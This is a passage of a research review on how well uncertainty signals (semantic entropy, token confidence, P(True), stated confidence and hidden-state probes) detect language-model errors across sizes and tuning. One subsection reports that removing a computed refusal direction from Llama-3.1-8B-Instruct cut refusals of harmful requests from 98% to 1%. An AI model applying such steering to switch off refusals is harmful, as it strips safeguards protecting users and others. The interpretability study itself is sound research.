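Tan and colleagues then tested four detectors on instruction-tuned models from 7B to 14B. For each model and dataset, they built one set of inconsistent errors and one of self-consistent errors, and added an equal number of right answers to each. Their probe was a small neural network that read the hidden state of the answer's last token. Their token score was the average log-probability of the tokens, which ranks answers exactly as token confidence does.

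Each cell gives the AUROC on inconsistent errors, then on self-consistent errors:

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Token confidence | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.882 / 0.461 | 0.819 / 0.633 | 0.763 / 0.625 | 0.925 / 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.923 / 0.522 | 0.846 / 0.624 | 0.802 / 0.684 | 0.927 / 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.825 / 0.478 | 0.659 / 0.457 | 0.759 / 0.616 | 0.889 / 0.825 |
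| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.912 / 0.445 | 0.715 / 0.536 | 0.837 / 0.748 | 0.947 / 0.863 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.876 / 0.543 | 0.752 / 0.548 | 0.674 / 0.529 | 0.858 / 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.907 / 0.443 | 0.648 / 0.493 | 0.852 / 0.705 | 0.957 / 0.851 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.821 / 0.363 | 0.735 / 0.586 | 0.763 / 0.660 | 0.865 / 0.773 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.909 / 0.449 | 0.861 / 0.628 | 0.855 / 0.750 | 0.906 / 0.816 |

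Semantic entropy detects inconsistent errors better than token confidence and P(True) in every row, but it detects self-consistent errors no better than guessing, and usually worse.

Entropy can do worse than guessing on self-consistent errors because zero is the lowest possible score. Such an error ties with right answers whose samples also agree, and it looks safer than any right answer whose samples vary. If 73% of right answers have unanimous samples, the AUROC is half of 0.73, or about 0.365, which is close to the Mistral result on SciQ. By this reasoning the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5, but two rows slightly exceed that. This is probably because Tan and colleagues defined the errors with 15 samples and computed the entropy from 10, so a few self-consistent errors may have had some variation in the smaller set.

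Token confidence and P(True) also get worse at detecting self-consistent errors, but their performance drops much less than that of sampling agreement. A wrong answer that the model repeats every time tends to have a high probability, so token confidence can't easily separate it from a right answer. P(True) has the model judge the answer separately, and the model sometimes rejects it even when every sample agrees.

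The probe has the highest AUROC on self-consistent errors in all eight rows, but it also does worse on them than on inconsistent errors, by 0.06 to 0.14. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, that gap grew to between 0.08 and 0.18. Some of what separates self-consistent errors from right answers in one subject apparently does not carry over to another. These results are evidence against the strongest version of the stability hypothesis. Hidden states contain information about self-consistent errors that the samples lack, but less than they contain about inconsistent errors.

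*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar collapse using a different selection of errors, keeping only answers to which the model had given a probability of at least 0.95. More than 68% of the instruction-tuned models' confident errors persisted across ten new samples. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.535 for a 7B Mistral model and 0.516 for an 8B Qwen model. The entropy of the next-token distribution at the final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, even though these answers all had high probabilities.

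### When the ranking changes

A model's overall AUROC depends on its mix of errors. Since AUROC averages over all wrong answers, the figure for a mixture is a weighted average:

AUROC = (1 − s) × AUROC on inconsistent errors + s × AUROC on self-consistent errors

Here s is the share of errors that are self-consistent. Tan and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their figures allow it. For Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ:

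Semantic entropy: 0.876 − 0.334 × s

Probe: 0.858 − 0.111 × s

Semantic entropy is the better signal if fewer than about 8% of the errors are self-consistent, and the probe is better if the share is higher. The two perform equally well when 0.018 = 0.223 × s, where s is the self-consistent share of the errors.

| Share of errors that are self-consistent | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.876 | 0.858 |
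| 8% | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| 25% | 0.793 | 0.830 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.803 |

No signal gets worse at either type of error in this table. The ranking changes only because the mix of errors does.

Applying this to growing models requires assuming, among other things, that the AUROC for each type of error stays the same at every size. Tan and colleagues' two Qwen2.5 models provide a check over a twofold range of sizes. The assumption is reasonable on TriviaQA, where the AUROCs of semantic entropy and the probe change by at most 0.012 between 7B and 14B. It is poor on SciQ, where they change by up to 0.078, and semantic entropy improves with size while the probe gets worse.

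The formula also holds only if both types of error are compared with similar sets of right answers. Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of error, but in practice a single probe would have to detect both. That would probably lower its AUROCs and move the crossing point to a higher share.

The crossing at 8% is also unusual. The probe leads on both types of error, so there is no crossing, for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on both datasets, for Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA and for Mistral-12B on SciQ. For Mistral-12B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy leads by 0.003 on inconsistent errors, and the lead disappears once 1% of errors are self-consistent. In the 8% case, Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ, the probe that Tan and colleagues trained on TriviaQA scored 0.903 on inconsistent errors, compared with 0.858 for the probe trained on SciQ itself, so the SciQ probe may have been a poor one.

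The slope of AUROC against the self-consistent share generalises better. Averaged over the eight rows, each ten-percentage-point rise in the share lowers the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.042, token confidence by 0.019, P(True) by 0.012 and the probe by 0.010. In most of these settings the probe starts ahead of semantic entropy, and its lead widens as the share rises.

The ranking of semantic entropy and P(True) is more likely to change. Semantic entropy does clearly better on inconsistent errors in all eight rows, but in seven of them P(True) has the higher overall AUROC once the share of self-consistent errors passes a threshold. That threshold ranges from 15% for Mistral-12B to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, both on TriviaQA. The exception is again Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ, where semantic entropy does better on both types of error.

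### Reading a second model's hidden states

Self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this to build a cross-model probe. They give the question and the answer to a second model, the verifier, and train another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score combines the two probes:

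score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × verifier's probe

They chose λ between 0 and 1 on separate validation data. The method needs one pass through the verifier, which takes much less compute than sampling ten or twenty more answers from two models.

The combined probe raised AUROC on self-consistent errors in all eight settings, by 0.015 to 0.082. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.866. The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B, except when Qwen2.5-14B was the model being checked, in which case it was Llama-3.1-70B. Detection of inconsistent errors also improved, and self-consistent errors remained harder to detect, with AUROC 0.04 to 0.10 lower.

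Tan and colleagues also compared verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ. The model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

A probe on a 3B model does almost as well as one on the 7B model that gave the answer. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that another model's hidden states usually predict errors about as well as the model's own. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the final score did not use the answering model's hidden states.

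The verifier reads a statement it did not write, as in Wu and Wei's Truth task, where larger models gave better probes. The large verifiers probably help mainly because they have more scientific knowledge than Qwen2.5-7B. If so, the method will help least with the largest models, which have no larger model to check them. The results with 3B verifiers suggest that the largest models would still benefit somewhat, since a different model makes different mistakes even when it has less knowledge, but the gains from the 3B verifiers were only 0.011 and 0.020.

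### The overall trend with size

Studies that directly measure the AUROC of semantic entropy find no steady fall as models grow, though it should fall if self-consistent errors make up a growing share of errors.

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SelfDoubt*, propose a score based on how often a reasoning model hedges and checks its work, and compare it with semantic entropy from ten samples. They plot four open-weight models by size, two from Qwen3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The benchmarks are BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro. The AUROCs for semantic entropy were:

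| Benchmark | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.732 | 0.727 | 0.819 | 0.779 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.646 | 0.760 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.873 | 0.756 |
| Average | 0.730 | 0.752 | 0.779 | 0.765 |

Most of the other scores in Pandey and colleagues' plots improve fairly steadily with size, but they describe semantic entropy as "less monotonic". From GPT-OSS 20B to 120B, its score rises by 0.114 on GPQA-Diamond and falls by 0.117 on MMLU-Pro. Each result is based on 180 to 300 questions, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The 14B and 20B models come from different developers, which leaves only two comparisons of size within a family. All four models reason before answering, so their results may not apply to the models that Tan and colleagues studied.

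*Mind the Gap* (2025) found a similar lack of trend on clinical questions. Larger models generally gave more reliable uncertainty scores, especially when asked for their confidence, but the gain was weaker for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was the best method overall and already worked well on Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model in the study, so it had less room to improve.

Overall AUROC can stay flat as models grow even if the share of self-consistent errors rises, because semantic entropy can get better at detecting the inconsistent ones. As a model learns more, its samples on questions it gets right should agree more often, which makes varied samples a clearer sign of error. Based on Tan and colleagues' SciQ figures, Qwen2.5-7B would have an overall AUROC of 0.755 if 20% of its errors were self-consistent, and Qwen2.5-14B would have the same AUROC if 36% of its errors were. Sampling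 would then miss a larger share of the 14B model's errors.

Answer length also affects the trend. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty scores on 12 open-weight models from 2B to 72B that answer questions about images. On multiple-choice questions, ten samples fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, even at temperature 1, so many of the scores were at or near zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Free-form answers fell into more than five groups.

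On answers of several sentences, the best sampling method was a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of strict groups. It led among the small and medium models, but among the models of 26B to 72B, P(True) led by 0.76 to 0.72. P(True) also needs only one extra pass through the model, instead of ten extra answers. Over all 12 models, P(True) averaged 0.72 and the sampling method 0.74, which implies about 0.70 and 0.75 for the eight smaller ones. P(True) therefore gained about 0.06 with size, while the sampling method lost about 0.03. P(True) also overtakes sampling in the calculation from Tan and colleagues' figures, but that calculation holds fixed how well models judge their own answers. Here, much of the change comes from larger models judging their answers better.

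## Stated confidence as models grow

Stated confidence becomes better calibrated as models grow, mostly because accuracy rises towards confidence that is already high in small models. It also gets better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but this improvement is less consistent and stops early in at least one model family.

### P(True) and P(IK) in the 2022 study

Kadavath and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 0.8B, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, larger models gave better calibrated probabilities. This result depended on the question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52B model chose that option too rarely.

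For open questions, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for typical answers. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, not AUROC. P(True) improved with model size on almost every task. The 52B model's answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall, and this gap in accuracy widened as models grew.

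They also trained a second score, P(IK), short for "I know", which estimates whether a model can answer a question before it proposes an answer. They drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were correct, for example, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then trained an extra output on the model to predict the label from the last token of the question. P(IK) resembles a probe, except that this training also changed the language model. They dropped a version in which the model wrote its confidence as a percentage, because it showed no major gains in early experiments.

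For the 52B model, P(IK) had these AUROCs:

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a passage (Lambada) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), in neither training set | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Transfer from TriviaQA to the other tasks improved with model size, and was better for ranking than for calibration. On arithmetic, P(IK) trained only on TriviaQA had a high AUROC but a Brier score of 0.194. Adding the other tasks to the training data cut the Brier score to 0.042.

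P(IK) probably largely measures how difficult a question is. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models with different pretraining data on the questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other did. This gap is about as modest as the advantage Ashuach and colleagues found for a probe on a model's own hidden states.

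Later work supports the finding that P(True) ranks answers well in large models. Seifi and colleagues found that it improved with model size on questions about images. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet on 99 TriviaQA questions. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet, and asking directly for a confidence number gave 0.956 and 0.937. DeepSeek got only about nine questions wrong, so differences this small mean little. Calibration was weaker, with DeepSeek's P(True) averaging 0.776 against an accuracy of 0.909. Kadavath and colleagues had warned that their results came from base models and that RLHF models would be less well calibrated.

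### Eighty models and three measures

Tao and colleagues compare the widest range of model sizes. Their 80 models run from 0.6B to 671B parameters and include closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each model answered the MMLU-Pro questions once. From each response, they computed token confidence, recorded the confidence number the model stated, and had Llama 4 Maverick score the hedging language.

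Averaged over all the models, hedging language had the best AUROC and the best ECE, about 10% better than the next method on each. Part of that lead comes from the small models' malformed responses. The scores also depend on which numbers the judging model assigns to hedging words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models on 11 probability words and found that the models collectively ranked the words in the same order as people do but assigned most of them higher numbers. For example, they put "possible" at about 51%, against 37% in human studies. A judge with this bias would distort the ECE of hedging language more than its AUROC.

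For the stated number, the Qwen3 models in their ordinary mode give the cleanest view of size:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.911 | 0.526 |
| 1.7B | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.898 | 0.584 |
| 4B | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.899 | 0.691 |
| 8B | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.907 | 0.712 |
| 14B | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.898 | 0.704 |
| 32B | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.925 | 0.689 |

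If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives its average confidence. If the model is underconfident at any level, the sum is too high. Tao and colleagues do not calculate this sum, but it stays between 0.90 and 0.93 for their models from 0.6B to 32B. Over that range, ECE fell by 0.435 and accuracy rose by 0.449. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for all of the improvement in calibration, with no sign that the larger models became less confident.

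*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reached the same conclusion by examining stated confidence directly. On science questions (ARC) and on TruthfulQA, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task and barely changed with size. Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence.

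The same arithmetic explains why weak models' stated confidence is so poorly calibrated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models that got 16% to 29% of MMLU-Pro questions right. Their stated confidence had an ECE 0.286 to 0.582 higher than their token probabilities did. The worst failures came when accuracy was low and the first token's probability was spread over several options, but the model still reported high confidence.

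Ranking follows a different pattern. In Qwen3, the AUROC of the stated number rises quickly up to 4B and then stays at about 0.70. Tao and colleagues conclude that the gains saturate with scale, but their results for other families don't show this:

| Family | AUROC of the stated number by size |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.513 (1B), 0.616 (4B), 0.678 (12B), 0.718 (27B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.596 (3B), 0.642 (7B), 0.683 (14B), 0.709 (32B) |
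| Llama 3.1 | 0.599 (8B), 0.638 (70B), 0.712 (405B) |

In these families, AUROC was still rising at the largest size, though no model here got far above 0.7. The size needed to reach a given AUROC varied widely between families, with Llama 3.1 needing 405B parameters to match Gemma 3 at 27B.

Calibration and ranking also followed different trends for the other two measures, token confidence and hedging language. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, the ECE of token confidence fell from 0.579 to 0.149, while its AUROC rose unevenly from 0.570 to 0.688, dipping to 0.572 at 8B. For hedging language, ECE improved from 0.356 to 0.218, but AUROC got worse.

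### Post-training, reasoning and quantization

Tao and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six Qwen3 models. Post-training raised the AUROC of stated numerical confidence at every size, by 0.025 to 0.096, and lowered its ECE by 0.03 to 0.07. They report consistent improvements for all three measures, but their table shows that the ECE of token confidence got worse in all six pairs, by up to 0.10.

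Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode lowered the ECE of stated confidence at all eight sizes, by 0.11 to 0.25. Most of this drop again came from higher accuracy. At 8B, for example, ECE fell by 0.247 and accuracy rose by 0.253. Reasoning also improved how well stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones, but by much less: AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.10 at every size except 0.6B.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It changed the AUROC and ECE of stated confidence by less than 0.03 in every Qwen3 model tested, with some increases and some decreases.

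Tao and colleagues also argue that accurate models do not necessarily have reliable confidence. Their main example is the 235B Qwen3 model in reasoning mode, which they describe as only moderately accurate, at 67%, yet among the best on all three measures. Their results table gives its accuracy as 0.880, so it is a poor example. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a better one, with an accuracy of 0.915 and an ECE of 0.075, but an AUROC of 0.578 for its stated confidence. It was well calibrated because it was nearly always confident and nearly always right, but its confidence did little to identify its errors. Its reported accuracy is probably too high, because Tao and colleagues dropped responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which happened most often with reasoning models.

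### The ceiling in small tuned models

A confidence score can rank answers only if it varies. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 TriviaQA questions each and had them report confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the reports were at or near the maximum, and no model passed the paper's test for a usable confidence signal. Offering ten verbal categories instead of numbers disrupted the task so badly that accuracy fell below 5% in six of the seven models.

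An invented example shows why a ceiling matters. Two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

| Model | Reported confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 92 | 58 |
| A | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| B | 100% | 25 | 23 |
| B | 98% | 25 | 18 |
| B | 95% | 25 | 12 |
| B | 82% | 25 | 7 |

Both models report about 94% confidence on average and have an ECE of 0.34, but model A has an AUROC of 0.56 and model B has 0.78. Model A's few lower reports are informative, since six of those eight answers are wrong. But its other 34 wrong answers have the same score as 58 right ones, so its AUROC could not have exceeded 0.60 even if all eight lower reports had been on wrong answers.

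Model B's stated confidences vary enough to rank its answers fairly well, although they are all too high. Remapping them to the observed accuracies would correct the calibration without changing the ranking.

A ceiling on stated confidence does less harm to ranking when the model is more accurate. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right, 92 reports are at the ceiling and the other eight all fall on wrong answers. AUROC is then 0.90. Reporting near-certainty that often would be a problem for a model that is right only half the time. Ranking could therefore still improve at larger sizes in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, even though median confidence stays constant, because the reports below the median can become more informative.

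Small models contain information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. A second study by Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B put 97.7% of its confidence reports at the ceiling, and that these reports had an AUROC of 0.554. On the same TriviaQA questions, the entropy of the first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.805.

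He then fine-tuned the model to report a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers had been correct. His planned version used only training questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high and the model learned to report high confidence every time. When he put the other questions back, AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, but the model almost always reported either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were correct 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were correct 77.1% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. He ran this version after seeing the first one fail, on one model and with one random seed, so the result needs replication.

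### Stated confidence up to 120B

Pandey and colleagues included stated confidence in their comparison of four open-weight reasoning models, and it improved with size more clearly than semantic entropy did. The last row repeats their averages for semantic entropy:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.832 |
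| GPQA-Diamond | 0.633 | 0.655 | 0.727 | 0.835 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.639 | 0.747 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.646 | 0.729 | 0.777 | 0.838 |
| Semantic entropy, average | 0.730 | 0.752 | 0.779 | 0.765 |

Within each family, the larger model has a higher AUROC for stated confidence on every benchmark. The average AUROC rises by 0.083 in Qwen3 and 0.061 in GPT-OSS, though some of the gains on single benchmarks are only about 0.02 and may be noise. Semantic entropy is the best signal on all three benchmarks at 4B, while stated confidence is the best on all three at 120B.

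Tao and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3 models. They also sampled ten more answers per question and measured how often these contradicted the original. The AUROC of this score rose from 0.628 at 0.6B to 0.817 at 32B. The AUROC of stated confidence came within 0.02 of it at 8B but was 0.13 lower at 32B. Unlike Pandey and colleagues' models, these were not in reasoning mode, and that difference may matter more than size.

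Pandey and colleagues also tested three commercial models, whose developers do not publish their sizes. Averaged over the three benchmarks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.80 for Grok 4.1 Fast, but only 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower than Qwen3 4B's score.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found a similar spread among 15 frontier models, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, which is what a system would get by guessing among four options and always reporting 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A model that always reported 100% would get that score with an accuracy of 63%, so a poor Brier score does not require poor accuracy. Size does seem to make the reports steadier, since *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence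 varied less with the wording of the request.

### Better judgement or different errors

Accuracy catching up with a constant level of confidence cannot alone explain the rise in AUROC, because AUROC depends on how confidence ranks the answers, not on its overall level. The rise could still come from a change in which questions the model gets wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues separated these explanations for P(True) by having models of each size judge answers written by models of every size. When the answers, and therefore the errors, were held fixed, AUROC rose with the size of the judge. For any given judge, however, answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong. A larger model is thus a better judge, but its own answers are harder to judge. The first effect was stronger, since AUROC also rose with size when each model judged itself.

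That experiment used base models and P(True). None of the studies of stated numbers has repeated it, so their AUROC trends mix the two effects. From the 8B to the 32B Qwen3 model, for example, accuracy rose by 0.11 and AUROC fell by 0.02. The larger model may be no better at judging its answers, or it may judge them better while making errors that are harder to spot. Having both models state their confidence in the same set of answers would show which is true.

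## What instruction and preference tuning leave unchanged inside the model

A probe trained on a base model to separate true statements from false ones works about as well on the tuned version without retraining. There is less evidence about probes that detect a model's own errors. Researchers have mostly retrained these probes for each checkpoint, and the retrained probes usually do slightly better after tuning.

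### The truth direction

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model with all of Meta's post-training, and a model from the Tülu 3 project with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT, also called instruction tuning). They repeated most of the work on Mistral-7B.

The models read short statements on six topics, such as "The city of Dar es Salaam is in Tanzania" and the same sentence ending in "Italy". For Llama, Du and colleagues copied the hidden state h at the last token of each statement from layer 12, then took a difference in means:

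t = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

The truthfulness direction, t, is the vector from the average false statement to the average true one. Each version of the model has its own t. Cosine similarity compares two of these vectors, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning perpendicular. The base, SFT and Instruct directions had high cosine similarity on both plotted datasets.

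Two similar directions can still classify statements differently, so they also used t as a probe:

P(true) = σ(h · t)

They computed t from five topics and tested it on the sixth. The important comparison is between the Instruct model's own probe and the base model's probe, both applied to the Instruct model's hidden states. The figures are accuracies in percent for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test topic | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
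|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish–English translation | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 |
| Average | 89.5 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

The base model's probe did better than the tuned model's own probe on three topics and worse on three, never by more than four points. On the SFT model, it did between 0.4 points worse and 2.2 points better than that model's own probe. On Mistral's Instruct model, it did 1.9 points better on average. It can do better because neither probe has seen the test topic, and the base model's direction may carry over to a new topic better.

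On the cities topic, however, the same base probe scored 81% on the base model and 96% on the Instruct model. Either tuning separated true and false statements more clearly along this direction, or it shifted all the hidden states relative to the probe's fixed threshold. AUROC would distinguish these explanations because it ignores the threshold, but Du and colleagues report only accuracy.

In a second experiment, Du and colleagues gave a model a false statement, replaced one of its hidden states with the matching one from a true statement, and measured how far the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Repeating this across layers and tokens maps where the model carries the fact. In Llama, the maps for the base and Instruct models had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Moving hidden states from the base model into a tuned model almost always worked, but moving them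 the other way often failed. This suggests that tuned models keep the base model's representations and develop new ones that the base model cannot use. A probe trained on the base model might miss the new ones.

### Steering with the direction, and refusal

The same vector can also change the model's verdict. Du and colleagues added t to the hidden states to push the verdict towards "TRUE", or subtracted it to push towards "FALSE". To measure the effect on false statements, they took the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before and after the intervention:

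effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the average starts at −0.8 and ends at 0.8, the effect is 1.6 / 1.8, or 0.89. An effect of 1 means the model now labels every false statement true with full confidence.

In Llama Instruct, the effect on the cities topic was 0.88 with the model's own direction and 0.90 with the base model's. On scientific facts, it was 0.62 and 0.66. In both model families, switching to the base model's direction changed the effect by at most 0.04. The tuned models therefore still use the base model's direction when they judge a statement.

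Steering a verdict is different from correcting an answer. *Detection Without Correction* found that steering along the directions its probes had identified did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven models it tested, which had 117 million to 7 billion parameters.

Du and colleagues ran similar tests on refusal. They computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and found that the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the tuned models. They then removed each version's direction from the Instruct model's hidden states, or added it, and counted refusals:

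| Direction applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, but adding it to the SFT model produced refusals to 85% of harmless requests. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the tuned model's own direction. Du and colleagues count this model as a failure of transfer, which is fair for adding the direction but not for removing it.

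The refusal result makes the truth result more convincing because it shows that these methods can detect a change when tuning causes one. It also shows that not all internal signals stay stable. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal direction changes. Tuning also trains models directly on how to answer questions, so the internal signs of a wrong answer may be less stable than the truth direction for simple statements.

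### Entropy neurons and output confidence

Tuned models often give higher probabilities to the tokens they write than base models do. Du and colleagues investigated whether entropy neurons could be a cause. These neurons, in the last layer, barely affect which token ranks first but scale all the token scores up or down, much like a temperature setting. The researchers identified them by taking the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, then selecting the ten whose effect was most even across the vocabulary.

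The base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared eight of these ten entropy neurons, and the base and SFT versions shared all ten. The Mistral-7B versions shared eight or nine, and the Llama-2-7B versions shared nine. The shared neurons also had nearly the same weights before and after tuning. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons do not explain the change in confidence.

Their test covers only the neurons' weights. A neuron with unchanged weights can still fire more strongly after tuning, because the earlier layers that feed it have changed. The result therefore rules out that tuning produces a different set of entropy neurons, but not that it changes the activity of the existing ones. The mechanism behind the sharpening that Yeom and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models also remains unknown.

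### Limits of the truth result

Du and colleagues gave every model version the same statements in their truth experiments, so they did not test probes on answers the models wrote. Wu and Wei's Truth task has the same limitation. When the base and tuned versions answer a question themselves, they may write different text, and the probe has to judge different answers.

Du and colleagues held out a topic each time, but all six topics consist of short, simple factual statements. The direction they found might survive tuning and still fail on long answers or summaries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, mostly using a chat-tuned Llama-2-7B. It reached 82% accuracy on new questions from that benchmark but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets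 raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%.

Their experiments do not isolate preference tuning either. The SFT and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B were trained separately from the same base model on different data, so a difference between them could come from any part of Meta's post-training. Du and colleagues suggest that preference tuning with DPO might explain some of the refusal results, but they did not test this. The Mistral SFT model performed at chance on the truth statements, so they dropped it from the probe tests. All the models in the truth experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

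The position of the probe may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied what models represent about who wrote a text. Post-training had little effect on how well probes worked on the text itself. But at the last position before the answer, probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts, even though the researchers trained and tested each probe on the same version of the model. Error probes often read this position, so tuning could affect them more than it affects probes on a supplied statement.

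### A model's own errors, before and after tuning

In the most extensive comparison, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model gave free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, including general knowledge, mathematics, film reviews and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The researchers graded the answers, left out refusals, and trained a separate linear probe to detect errors for each model and dataset.

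On TriviaQA with Mistral's Instruct model, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 when it read the hidden state at the end of the answer itself, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the sentence. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the better place to read is the end of "Hartford".

Orgad and colleagues give separate results for each dataset. Averaged over all ten, the AUROCs are:

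| Signal | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the exact answer | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Lowest token probability in the exact answer | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

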